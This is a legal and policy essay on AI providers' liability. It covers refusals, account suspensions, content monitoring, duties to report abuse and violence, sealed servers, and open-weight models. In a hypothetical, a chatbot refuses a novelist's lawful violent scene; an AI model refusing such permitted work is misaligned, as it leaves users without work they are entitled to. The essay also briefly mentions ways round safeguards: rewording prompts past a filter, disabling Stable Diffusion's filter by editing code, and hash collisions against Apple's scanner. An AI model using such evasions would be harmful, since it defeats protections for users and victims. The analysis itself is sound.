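The argument for wide discretion is strongest when the provider's system generates the output, because a court may hold the provider directly liable for it. Sometimes the law requires a refusal. In practice, the EU's ban on nudification tools requires the provider of a general image editor to refuse nudification requests. The provider also knows the model's weaknesses better than its customers do, which was Amodei's reason for refusing to let Claude control weapons.

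Others would treat large providers more like utilities, which must serve all customers on reasonable terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that methods used against neo-Nazis would soon be used against others (Fortune, 2017). It was particularly worried about internet infrastructure companies because they often have few competitors. The same concern applies to AI if a few companies supply the models most people use for writing and research, and all refuse the same lawful subjects. Phrases such as "otherwise objectionable" give users little idea in advance of what those subjects are.

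The comparison with a telephone company is imperfect because a model composes new text instead of carrying its customers' words. A duty to write whatever a customer lawfully requests would force the provider to produce statements for which it might be liable, so lawmakers could hardly impose that duty without also limiting the provider's liability. Even Cloudflare's claim to be a utility had critics, and the company did more than passively carry traffic. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* points out that it had concealed who hosted the forum, which made it harder for people to complain to the host.

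Defenders of provider discretion add that a dissatisfied user can switch to another model or download an open-weight one. That is a fair answer to someone who wants one paragraph written, but it is less convincing for a business that has built its product around a single model and gets a day's notice, as Parler did.

Providers should have broad freedom to refuse particular outputs, but they should normally give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal before they close an account. German law already comes close to this. However, detailed reasons can help an abuser get round a filter, as xAI says Harwood did by rewording his requests. A provider might therefore tell a user which rule they broke without explaining how it detected the breach. In an emergency, it might suspend the account before giving notice.

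### A novelist and a murder scene

A crime writer subscribes to a chatbot, uploads a draft chapter, and asks for a scene in which a kidnapper tortures and kills an adult. The scene would be lawful, contain nothing sexual, and not teach anyone to commit a crime. The model refuses. The writer rewords the request twice, and the provider's software suspends the account, which also holds two years of the writer's notes.

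The writer should first check whether the policy prohibits the scene. Many policies target real threats and encouragement of violence, and Google's allows exceptions for art. The refusal may be a filter's mistake. If so, a complaint that explains the scene is fiction and quotes the policy is more likely to succeed than a lawsuit.

In the United States, the writer has almost no claim over the refusal. The provider has not promised to write every scene, the First Amendment does not bind it, and Section 230(c)(2) lists "excessively violent" material as one of its categories. The suspension is only slightly easier to challenge, because *Ryan* favours the provider and most contracts allow immediate suspension. The writer could best argue that the provider broke a specific promise, such as one to give notice, or that it advertised the service for crime fiction and then refused to provide it. Either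 argument might lead to a refund, but an American court is very unlikely to order the provider to generate the scene.

In Germany, the provider can also refuse lawful violent fiction if it has an objective reason and its terms are clear. For example, it might want to keep the service suitable for younger users, or to avoid any risk of committing the offence of distributing material that glorifies cruel violence. A rule against "anything we dislike" would be much harder to defend.

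The German writer has a stronger case than the provider on the suspension. The writer can argue from the 2021 Facebook rulings that a clause allowing suspension without notice, reasons or a hearing is invalid. Three requests for a fictional murder are not an emergency that would justify such a suspension. If the provider counts as a host, the writer can also demand a statement of reasons under Article 17, but can't use the complaint procedure in Article 20, because the chatbot does not publish users' work. A court could order the provider to reopen the account, but the filter could still block the scene.

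A professional novelist may not count as a consumer under German law. German law also protects businesses against unreasonable standard terms, but less strictly, and this protection may not apply if the parties validly agreed to use another country's law. Someone who writes as a hobby can usually rely on German consumer protection whatever the contract says. Both would benefit from keeping copies of their notes outside the provider's service.

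## What a provider may read, must report and is taken to know

A provider can enforce its rules only by examining what users send, and anything it finds may count as knowledge in a later lawsuit. If it knows about a particular file, it may have to remove it or report a crime. This gives providers a reason not to look, but ignorance does not always protect them.

### How monitoring works

Most monitoring is automatic. One method compares uploaded images with pictures that investigators have already identified as child sexual abuse material. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports, keep databases of digital signatures called hashes, each calculated from a verified image. The provider calculates the hash of an upload and looks for a match. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's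 second reading* (2026) explains that nobody can rebuild the picture from its hash.

Matching makes few mistakes, but it finds only pictures already in a database, so it misses those a model has just generated. According to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the European Commission says reports of newly created abuse material have increased more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI.

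Providers find new material with classifiers, models that estimate how likely a text or image is to belong to a forbidden category. The provider chooses the score at which the software flags content. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent users. Employees or contractors may then review the flagged content, often without knowing why the user sent it. Stored logs let the provider look for patterns across requests, such as a user who keeps rewording a refused instruction.

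### Retention and zero-retention contracts

The table gives retention periods from terms that three companies had published by late 2025, which they may have changed since.

| Service | Usual period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Legal reasons; features that store data for the customer |
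| Claude, consumer accounts | Up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules |
| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |

Some business customers can get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after returning the answer. Automated checks still run while the model processes the request. Even under such a contract, OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep an image for human review if its software detected possible child abuse material. Some models, such as Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, are not available with zero retention.

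A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

In the United States, the contract largely determines what a provider may read. In the EU, a provider that acts as controller also needs a lawful ground under the GDPR, must tell users about the monitoring and may collect only what it needs. Before uploading claim files, the insurer should check whether the provider's staff may read them and whether the insurer can switch off that review.

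### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users upload 1 million files, of which 10 are unlawful. A classifier catches 90 percent of the unlawful files and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the lawful ones.

| | Unlawful files | Lawful files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 998,990 | About 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the classifier clears 99.9 percent of lawful files. If *p* is the share of files that are unlawful, *d* the share of unlawful files the classifier catches, and *f* the share of lawful files it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, false flags outnumber true ones unless *f* is comparably small.

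The same classifier is much more useful where unlawful files are more common. If 1,000 of the million files were unlawful, it would flag 900 of them and about 999 lawful ones, so nearly half its flags would be correct. This is a good reason to search accounts that are already under suspicion rather than all accounts.

A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a reviewer independently caught 90 percent of the unlawful files and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the lawful ones, about eight true flags and one false flag would remain. But a picture that misleads the software may mislead the reviewer for the same reason.

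In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to Google's cloud, where software flagged them, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. The New York Times reported the case in August 2022.

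The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. It told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash in the pictures and that it had found another video it considered problematic. The reviewers had the images but lacked the key evidence, the doctor's diagnosis.

A provider may have to report such a picture before it can learn all the facts, but it does not have to block the user's access to everything else. It could block the file and the risky feature, let the user download unrelated material, and reconsider the decision once the police have finished.

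### The EU ban on general monitoring duties

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids governments and courts in EU countries to make intermediaries monitor everything they transmit or store, or actively search for signs of illegal activity. It does not stop companies from choosing to monitor.

A court can still order a company to look for something specific. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), a case about an insult to an Austrian politician, the EU Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the rule. It held that a court could order Facebook to remove copies of a post already found unlawful. The order could also cover posts with essentially the same message, as long as Facebook did not have to assess each one afresh.

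On that reasoning, a court could order a provider to stop repeating a particular false accusation of fraud, but could not make it investigate every statement users store about people. Article 8 protects a provider less for output, because it covers information that an intermediary transmits or stores. If the summary in the report request is the provider's own content, a duty to check it is similar to the ordinary duty to make a product properly.

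### Scanning for child abuse material in Europe

The EU's temporary rules on scanning for child abuse are an exception to the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of private messages. Without an exception, a messaging company can break that directive even if it scans voluntarily. The rules are often mistaken for an exception to Article 8.

The previous exception expired on April 3, 2026, because the EU's institutions could not agree on an extension. In July they adopted a new one that runs until April 3, 2028. Parliament had narrowed it on July 9, according to its *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The exception does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of services it does not cover.

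The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, also excludes audio and sets these conditions:

- The company must use the least intrusive technology available, and software that scans text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse.
- A person must confirm suspected grooming, or material that nobody has previously identified, before the company reports it.
- The company must tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain.
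- It must publish yearly figures, including how often each technology wrongly flags something.
- It may keep data about a suspected case for no more than 12 months.

The exception covers services that people use to communicate with each other, such as messaging and web-based email. A standalone chatbot answers one user, so it probably falls outside both the confidentiality rule and the exception. Its provider would then have to justify scanning under the GDPR alone. An assistant built into a messaging app is harder to classify, especially if it reads other people's messages.

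Negotiations on a permanent law began with a proposal in 2022 and were still unfinished in early December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. They had not agreed whether companies may search for new material and grooming, or whether detection should be limited to specific targets and need a judge's approval. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that, ahead of the next talks on December 8, civil society groups warned that surveillance was gradually being added back into the text. The base-rate example supports targeted searches, although they would miss offenders who are not yet suspected.

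### The American duty to report

The US federal law 18 U.S.C. § 2258A requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. According to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report as soon as reasonably possible after it obtains "actual knowledge" of the relevant facts. The law covers realistic generated pictures of identifiable children as well as photographs of real abuse. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), companies may also report some offences that have not yet happened.

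The law does not require companies to search for such material, so a company that never looks may never have to report any. It must still act on a complaint that gives it actual knowledge. Under *Title 18, §2258A*, a company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for a repeat offence. For smaller companies, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. After reporting, a company must preserve the material for a year.

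Leaving the search voluntary helps avoid a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches on the government's orders may count as its agent. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images to known abuse material and reported them without any employee opening them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open the files. Human review can therefore make a report more useful to investigators, but the company then cannot deny that it knew about the material.

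A provider's report may not give the police what they need. In the California class action over altered childhood photographs, a plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images from a picture of her at age 11. Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say that xAI's report to NCMEC included only the original, innocent photograph, not the generated images. They allege that the report also left out the IP address, which could have helped to locate the stepfather, and that xAI ignored investigators' repeated requests, delaying the investigation for weeks.

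The complaint also says NCMEC found that police could not act on 90 percent of xAI's reports because the reports lacked information about users. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the 73,000 reports that xAI cites in its suit against Harwood are weak evidence of effective enforcement. Omitting the images may still not have violated the reporting statute, which has traditionally let companies decide much of what a report contains.

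### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

No equivalent federal law requires American AI companies to report users who may be planning violence. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not told the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

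After the shooting, OpenAI said it had banned the account in June 2025 and considered contacting the Canadian police. It had decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI later disclosed that the user had opened a second account, and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the first one under its revised criteria.

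Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI in California on September 2, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the number of claims at 37. British Columbia sued on September 21, accusing the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

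The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. This allegation is based on what whistleblowers told The Wall Street Journal, so it still needs direct evidence. British Columbia's attorney general also says OpenAI refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The wording of those chats may decide the case, because a stated plan to attack a school is far stronger evidence of a foreseeable danger than an interest in guns.

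### Is there a duty to warn?

In American law, people generally have no duty to protect others from a third party's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The best-known example of such a relationship is in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

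The Tumbler Ridge claimants can argue that OpenAI was in a similar position once its staff had discussed the account. OpenAI can answer that a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess danger, whereas its reviewers saw text from a stranger. *Tarasoff* also involved an identifiable victim. Claimants can also argue that a company that undertakes to screen for threats must do so with reasonable care. If courts accept this argument too readily, though, companies could reduce their liability by not screening at all.

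The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise the question of what OpenAI could have known. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In August 2026, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

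OpenAI's argument that it did not know helps it more in Florida than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its own safety team had already flagged the user. But the argument does not answer every claim in Florida. If ChatGPT gave practical help with an attack, a claimant can challenge the design that allowed it, whether or not anyone at OpenAI read the conversation.

US law allows a communications or storage company to disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether this duty covers a chatbot depends on whether the provider counts as a host for the stored conversation.

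Florida's attorney general has proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Such a law would give companies a strong incentive to report more. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, describes the opposing concern of users' confidentiality. Very few people who write about violence commit any, so a low threshold for reporting would send the police to the homes of many innocent people, perhaps including the crime writer with the kidnapping scene. It might also discourage people with violent thoughts from describing them to anyone.

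The better rule would probably require a provider to report a specific and credible threat that a trained person has reviewed, even if the attack is not imminent. OpenAI used to require imminence, which was too strict for an attack that someone might plan for months. A provider should also record why it did or did not report, because a court will otherwise have to reconstruct the decision from memories and leaks.

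### Is a provider safer if it does not look?

The answer depends on what kind of knowledge the particular law requires.

| Rule | What matters | Does ignorance help? |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to report child abuse material | Actual knowledge | Yes |
| EU hosting exemption | Actual knowledge; for damages, also facts that make illegality apparent | Often, until someone complains |
| US defamation of a public figure | Knowledge of falsity, or reckless disregard for the truth | Partly |
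| Negligence | What a reasonably careful company would have foreseen and done | Rarely |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Foreseeable misuse and adequate safeguards | No |
| EU product liability; direct copyright infringement in the US | The defect or the copying itself | No |

Not knowing about unlawful material is most useful to a company that only stores files, because it helps the company keep the hosting exemption. When a provider generates content, the unlawful material is often its own output, and the relevant laws deal more with how it designed and tested the model. If it refused to read the logs, it would also lack the evidence that its safeguards work.

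A court may also treat a company's wilful blindness as knowledge. Even if the company monitors nothing, complaints, press reports and its own tests can show what it should have foreseen.

It is less clear how much an automated flag proves. A high score from a classifier whose flags are usually wrong does not show that the company knew a particular file was unlawful, and the base-rate example gives the company a good argument on this point. A match with a verified abuse image is much stronger evidence. A reviewer's note confirming the match is stronger still, and doing nothing after such a note is the company's worst option.

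In the photograph request, the provider gains almost nothing by not looking, because the nudification rules require safeguards or impose liability regardless of what it knew. In the report request, monitoring for abuse would probably not reveal the error, since a summary that mentions fraud looks ordinary. Checking the summary against the uploaded papers would help, and software can do that without an employee seeing them. In the novel request, a filter might recognise a well-known book but not determine whether the user is allowed to translate it, so the provider can reasonably wait for a complaint unless it invites such uploads in its advertising.

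## What changes when the model runs on the user's device

A company can also avoid seeing users' material at all, either by sealing its servers or by using an on-device model, which runs on the user's phone or computer. Laws that regulate a service, such as the American duty to report child abuse material, apply much less once the model no longer runs on the company's servers, but laws that regulate a product still apply to whoever made and marketed it.

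### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who processes the request | Who can see it | Who can stop it mid-use | Who can correct the model later | Main legal roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | Provider | Provider's systems and sometimes its staff | Provider | Provider, for everyone at once | Provider; controller for consumers, usually processor for businesses |
| Hosted model with zero retention | Provider | Provider's systems during processing; staff only in exceptional cases | Provider | Provider | The same |
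| Hosted model on sealed servers | Operator of the sealed system | By design, only the user | Built-in filters; the operator can only withdraw the service generally | Operator, by releasing new software | Provider, and probably controller |
| Company's own model on the device | User's device | User | User and built-in filters | Company, if the user installs the update | Manufacturer, and usually provider under the AI Act |
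| Downloaded open-weight model | User's device | User | User | Nobody can recall existing copies | Developer of the model; anyone who builds it into a product is that product's manufacturer |

An open-weight model does not have to run locally. If a website runs one on its own servers and lets visitors upload photographs, the website is the provider of a hosted model, and the first row applies.

A single product can also use both the device and servers. Apple's AI features run simple requests on the phone and send harder ones to sealed servers, so the first step after an incident is to find out where the model ran. On Google's Pixel phones, the network log in the settings shows requests that went to the company's sealed system.

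Under zero retention, the provider still runs the model and can refuse a request. But it keeps no history that would help it notice a user rewording a refused request, and it has no record to produce in court.

### How a sealed server works

Ordinary encryption protects a message in transit, but a model has to work on the decrypted text. Confidential computing is server hardware that processes data in a sealed state that the operator is designed to be unable to read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system of that name, which the company introduced in 2024:

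1. The phone prepares the request without the user's identity. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
2. The servers prove cryptographically which software they are running. The phone checks the proof against a public log of releases.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of verified servers can open it. The equipment that directs traffic has no key.
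4. A server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login and no general logging tool, so even an engineer dealing with an outage cannot look inside.
5. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can look for flaws.

Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a faulty version could run for a while before outsiders examine it. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits thought the design far better than many others, but noted that the promise to retain nothing could hold only if Apple used the system to answer requests and not to train models.

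Google launched a similar system in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), staff cannot reach user data even in an emergency. Google published digital fingerprints of its server software and had an outside firm audit the design. It planned to let independent experts inspect the servers' proofs but had not yet done so, so at launch Google's users had to take more on trust than Apple's did. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) mentions Private Processing, Meta's comparable system.

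In 2026, Apple began running some of these requests on Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple "retains complete control over PCC software" wherever the servers are, and that its devices trust only software it has approved. Apple is therefore the provider, although Google owns the machines. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS owns the machines and operates the service.

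### Does an operator that cannot read a request control the output?

The operator controls the output in general by choosing the model, writing its standing instructions and setting filters that can refuse a request inside the sealed server. But it cannot open a suspicious picture or ban a user for what they asked, because the request does not identify the user.

Most tests for deciding whose output it is depend on the general kind of control. If a model on a sealed server generates a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, the company has contributed the defamatory part, as it would have on an ordinary server. The Munich court's point that only Google could influence its algorithms would also apply to a sealed server.

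Sealing the server does not clearly remove the operator's duties under the GDPR. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the EU Court of Justice held that a religious community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it never had access to them. The court relied on the community's part in deciding why and how members collected the notes. An operator that designs a sealed assistant and decides what it does with users' data seems to be in a similar position.

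The operator is in a better position under laws that require knowledge. Apple cannot have actual knowledge of an abusive picture it has never seen, so the American duty to report would normally begin only when someone complains. A claimant could call the design wilful blindness, but the operator can answer that it sealed the system to protect everyone's privacy, before it suspected anyone. That is a good answer unless internal documents show that it sealed a particular feature because it expected abuse there.

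A sealed system also leaves the operator without the records it would need for a Section 230 defence. In the report request, the only copies of the papers and the summary might be on the clerk's computer, so the accused person should ask the insurer at once to preserve them.

Proving that safeguards work is harder too, but still possible. The operator can test its filters before release and keep the results. Google's system can also produce anonymous statistics, which could in principle show how often a filter blocks requests without revealing the requests themselves.

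### What the maker still answers for

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software wherever it runs, so moving the model to a phone does not end the maker's liability. According to the preamble, the maker is not liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install a safety update that the maker supplied. If a company builds free open-source software into a product it sells, the company, not the unpaid author, is liable for defects in that software.

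American copyright law is more favourable to makers. Film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because the recorders were "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". People mostly recorded programmes to watch later. Many copyright owners did not object, and the Court held that such recording was fair use even when they did. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court borrowed the rule from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods that have lawful uses as well as infringing ones.

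The majority also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the point of sale. A developer that publishes a model is in a similar position, whereas the provider of a hosted model has contact with the user at every request. Since *Cox*, that difference matters less for contributory infringement, because the Court now applies the same narrow test to services.

Where the model runs still matters for the other copyright claims. If the reader in the novel request translates the book with a model on a laptop, the copying happens on the reader's own machine. The publisher can no longer argue that the developer made the translation, as it could with a remote recorder or a hosted model. Vicarious liability is also unlikely, because the developer has no practical way to supervise the reader.

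The publisher's remaining claim is that the model file itself contains the novel. The High Court in London rejected this kind of claim in *Getty*, subject to appeal, but the Munich court in *GEMA* held that memorised lyrics inside a model are a copy. If the Munich view prevails, an open-weight developer could be worse off than a hosted provider, because the developer would be giving a copy to everyone who downloads the model.

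Betamax is a rule about secondary liability for copyright infringement. It gives no defence to claims involving negligence, defective design or child abuse material, although developers sometimes cite it as if it protected every tool with a lawful use.

### How the AI Act treats open-weight models

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces the Act's exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices under Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. A nudification app therefore remains banned even if its code is published.

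Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the developer of an open-source model does not have to supply the usual technical documentation but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. EUbusiness reports that the European Commission's guidelines limit this exemption to models that meet transparency conditions. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

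A model needs more than published parameters to count as "open source" in this sense. Under the guidelines, its licence must not bar commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users, though it may contain proportionate safety restrictions.

Somebody who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, roles depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system. The guidelines' rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Removing safeguards takes far less. But someone who builds the modified model into an app and markets it is the provider of a new system, and the nudification ban applies to systems.

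The extent of the original developer's liability under the ban is disputed. While the ban was being negotiated, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that whoever removes the safeguards should be liable, because no developer can prevent every workaround. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, accepts that the final text tries to distinguish between purpose-built tools, poorly protected systems and deliberate misusers. The groups still fear that open-source developers will be liable merely because someone else adapted their work.

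That concern is reasonable where removing the safeguard takes real skill, but weaker where the safeguard was never part of the model. The safety filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was a separate program that users could disable by editing a line or two of code. The ban covers results that people can reproduce without significant technical changes, and such an edit is hardly significant. Filtering the training data, by contrast, changes what the model learns, so the protection is present in every copy of the model, although later training can partly undo it. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists training-data filtering first among its recommended measures.

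According to Mayer Brown (2026), a company breaks the ban by placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures. A hosted provider can improve weak measures the next day, but an open-weight developer has to get them right before release. The developer has little official guidance for this because, as the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new ban.

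### The claims against Stability AI

A court in California may be the first to decide how much an open-weight developer owes to people harmed by its model. On July 14, 2026, the plaintiffs suing xAI over altered childhood photographs added Stability AI as a defendant. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the new claims concern the three original plaintiffs, teenagers from Tennessee. The plaintiffs allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's image tools.

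According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the complaint alleges that Stability released the first version of Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included child abuse material. A Stanford study found such material in the underlying dataset in 2023. Stability filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 in November 2022. Some users complained of censorship, and the plaintiffs say the company then weakened the restrictions to win them back.

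Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, proposes a separate nationwide class for people whose childhood pictures were altered with apps built on Stability's models. The claims rely on Masha's Law, a federal law that lets victims of child abuse material sue, on the federal trafficking statute, and on state law, including a claim of defective design. Stability says that safety is a top priority and that it has robust safeguards.

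Version 2 is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it was a safer design that the company had built and released. In many American states, a claimant who alleges defective design must show that such a design was feasible. An academic paper that Michigan Public cites found that people generated a higher proportion of sexual content with a later Stability model than with version 2, which was much less popular than the models before and after it.

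Causation is the weaker part of the case. Stability did not run the app, and it generally cannot see what people ask a downloaded model to do. At least two others, the app's maker and the perpetrator, made choices after the model's release that led to the picture. The plaintiffs will also have to show which version the app used, because another company, Runway, published the popular version 1.5. Runway removed it from the main download site in 2024, but people had already copied it elsewhere.

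If the plaintiffs win, developers will have reason to build safeguards into the model, because they cannot add them to copies people have already downloaded. If Stability wins on the grounds that others misused its model, victims may be left to sue app makers who are hard to find and perpetrators who cannot pay.

### What a licence can do without a server

A provider that hosts the model can enforce its acceptable-use policy by closing a user's account. The table compares four sets of terms from 2025 for models that run on users' machines.

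| Model | Main restrictions | Practical means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models, as offered to app developers | No pornography, no fraud, no evading the built-in guardrails | The guardrails; Apple can reject or remove the app |
| Google's Gemma 3 | A list of prohibited uses, which licensees must pass on | Termination; Google also reserves a right to restrict use remotely |
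| Meta's Llama 4 | An acceptable-use policy; a separate licence above 700 million monthly users; no rights for companies based in the EU | Termination |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | A standard open-source licence (Apache 2.0) and a short policy to obey the law | Almost none |

Apple's terms are the most enforceable because Apple does not give people a model file they are free to change. Apps reach the model through the phone's operating system, which checks both the prompt and the output. A rule can therefore work without a server as long as the user cannot easily replace the software that enforces it.

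Google's right to restrict Gemma remotely has little effect on a copy on a disconnected laptop, but it could affect one running on Google's cloud. Google dropped its special terms for Gemma in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what people use the model for.

A developer can end the licence of someone who breaks it and then sue for copyright infringement if that person keeps using the model. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source licence can be enforced this way. But this works only if copyright protects a model's parameters, which no court has settled. It may not, because a computer calculates the parameters and American copyright requires a human author. A developer can avoid this problem by suing for breach of contract, but only against people who agreed to the terms. In February 2023,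 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted it on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests but could not retrieve the copies.

Licences therefore work mainly against businesses that can be found and have something to lose. They also help the developer show that it forbade a use. The colleague in the photograph request gets nothing directly from the licence, because it is an agreement between the developer and the person who downloaded the model.

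### Apple's plan to scan photographs on the phone

A company can police material on a user's own device. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service.

The phone would calculate a hash of each picture, compare it with a database of verified images, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could decrypt the results only after an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies, close the account if they confirmed the matches, and report it to NCMEC.

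The threshold was meant to prevent false accusations. If one lawful photograph in a million matched by accident, someone with 10,000 photographs would have about a 1 percent chance of even one false match. Thirty independent false matches in the same account would be practically impossible. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

That calculation covers accidents but not deliberate attacks. Within weeks, researchers extracted the matching software from the iPhone and made harmless-looking pictures that produced the same hash as unrelated ones. Civil liberties groups objected more broadly that a government could order Apple to add political images to the database. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Two years later, abuse survivors sued the company for dropping it.

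Apple kept a milder measure, in which software on a child's phone can recognise nudity in messages, blur the picture and show a warning, without notifying Apple. An on-device image editor could handle the photograph request similarly, by refusing to undress the colleague and reporting nothing. This would stop most people with little loss of privacy, but not someone who installs an open-weight model and removes the filter.

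### Does liability for hosted models push misuse onto local ones?

Opponents of strict liability for hosted models argue that it would drive abusers to local ones, where nobody can refuse a request or report a crime. This is only partly right, because the effect depends on whether local models are good enough and how many people would bother to install one.

Local models are good enough for many harmful purposes. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run language models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. A phone can do much less. But making a fake nude from a person's photograph does not require the newest model, and people have done it with 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion.

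In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported that offenders favoured open AI models that they could run offline. It had found 20,254 AI-generated pictures on one dark-web forum in a single month.

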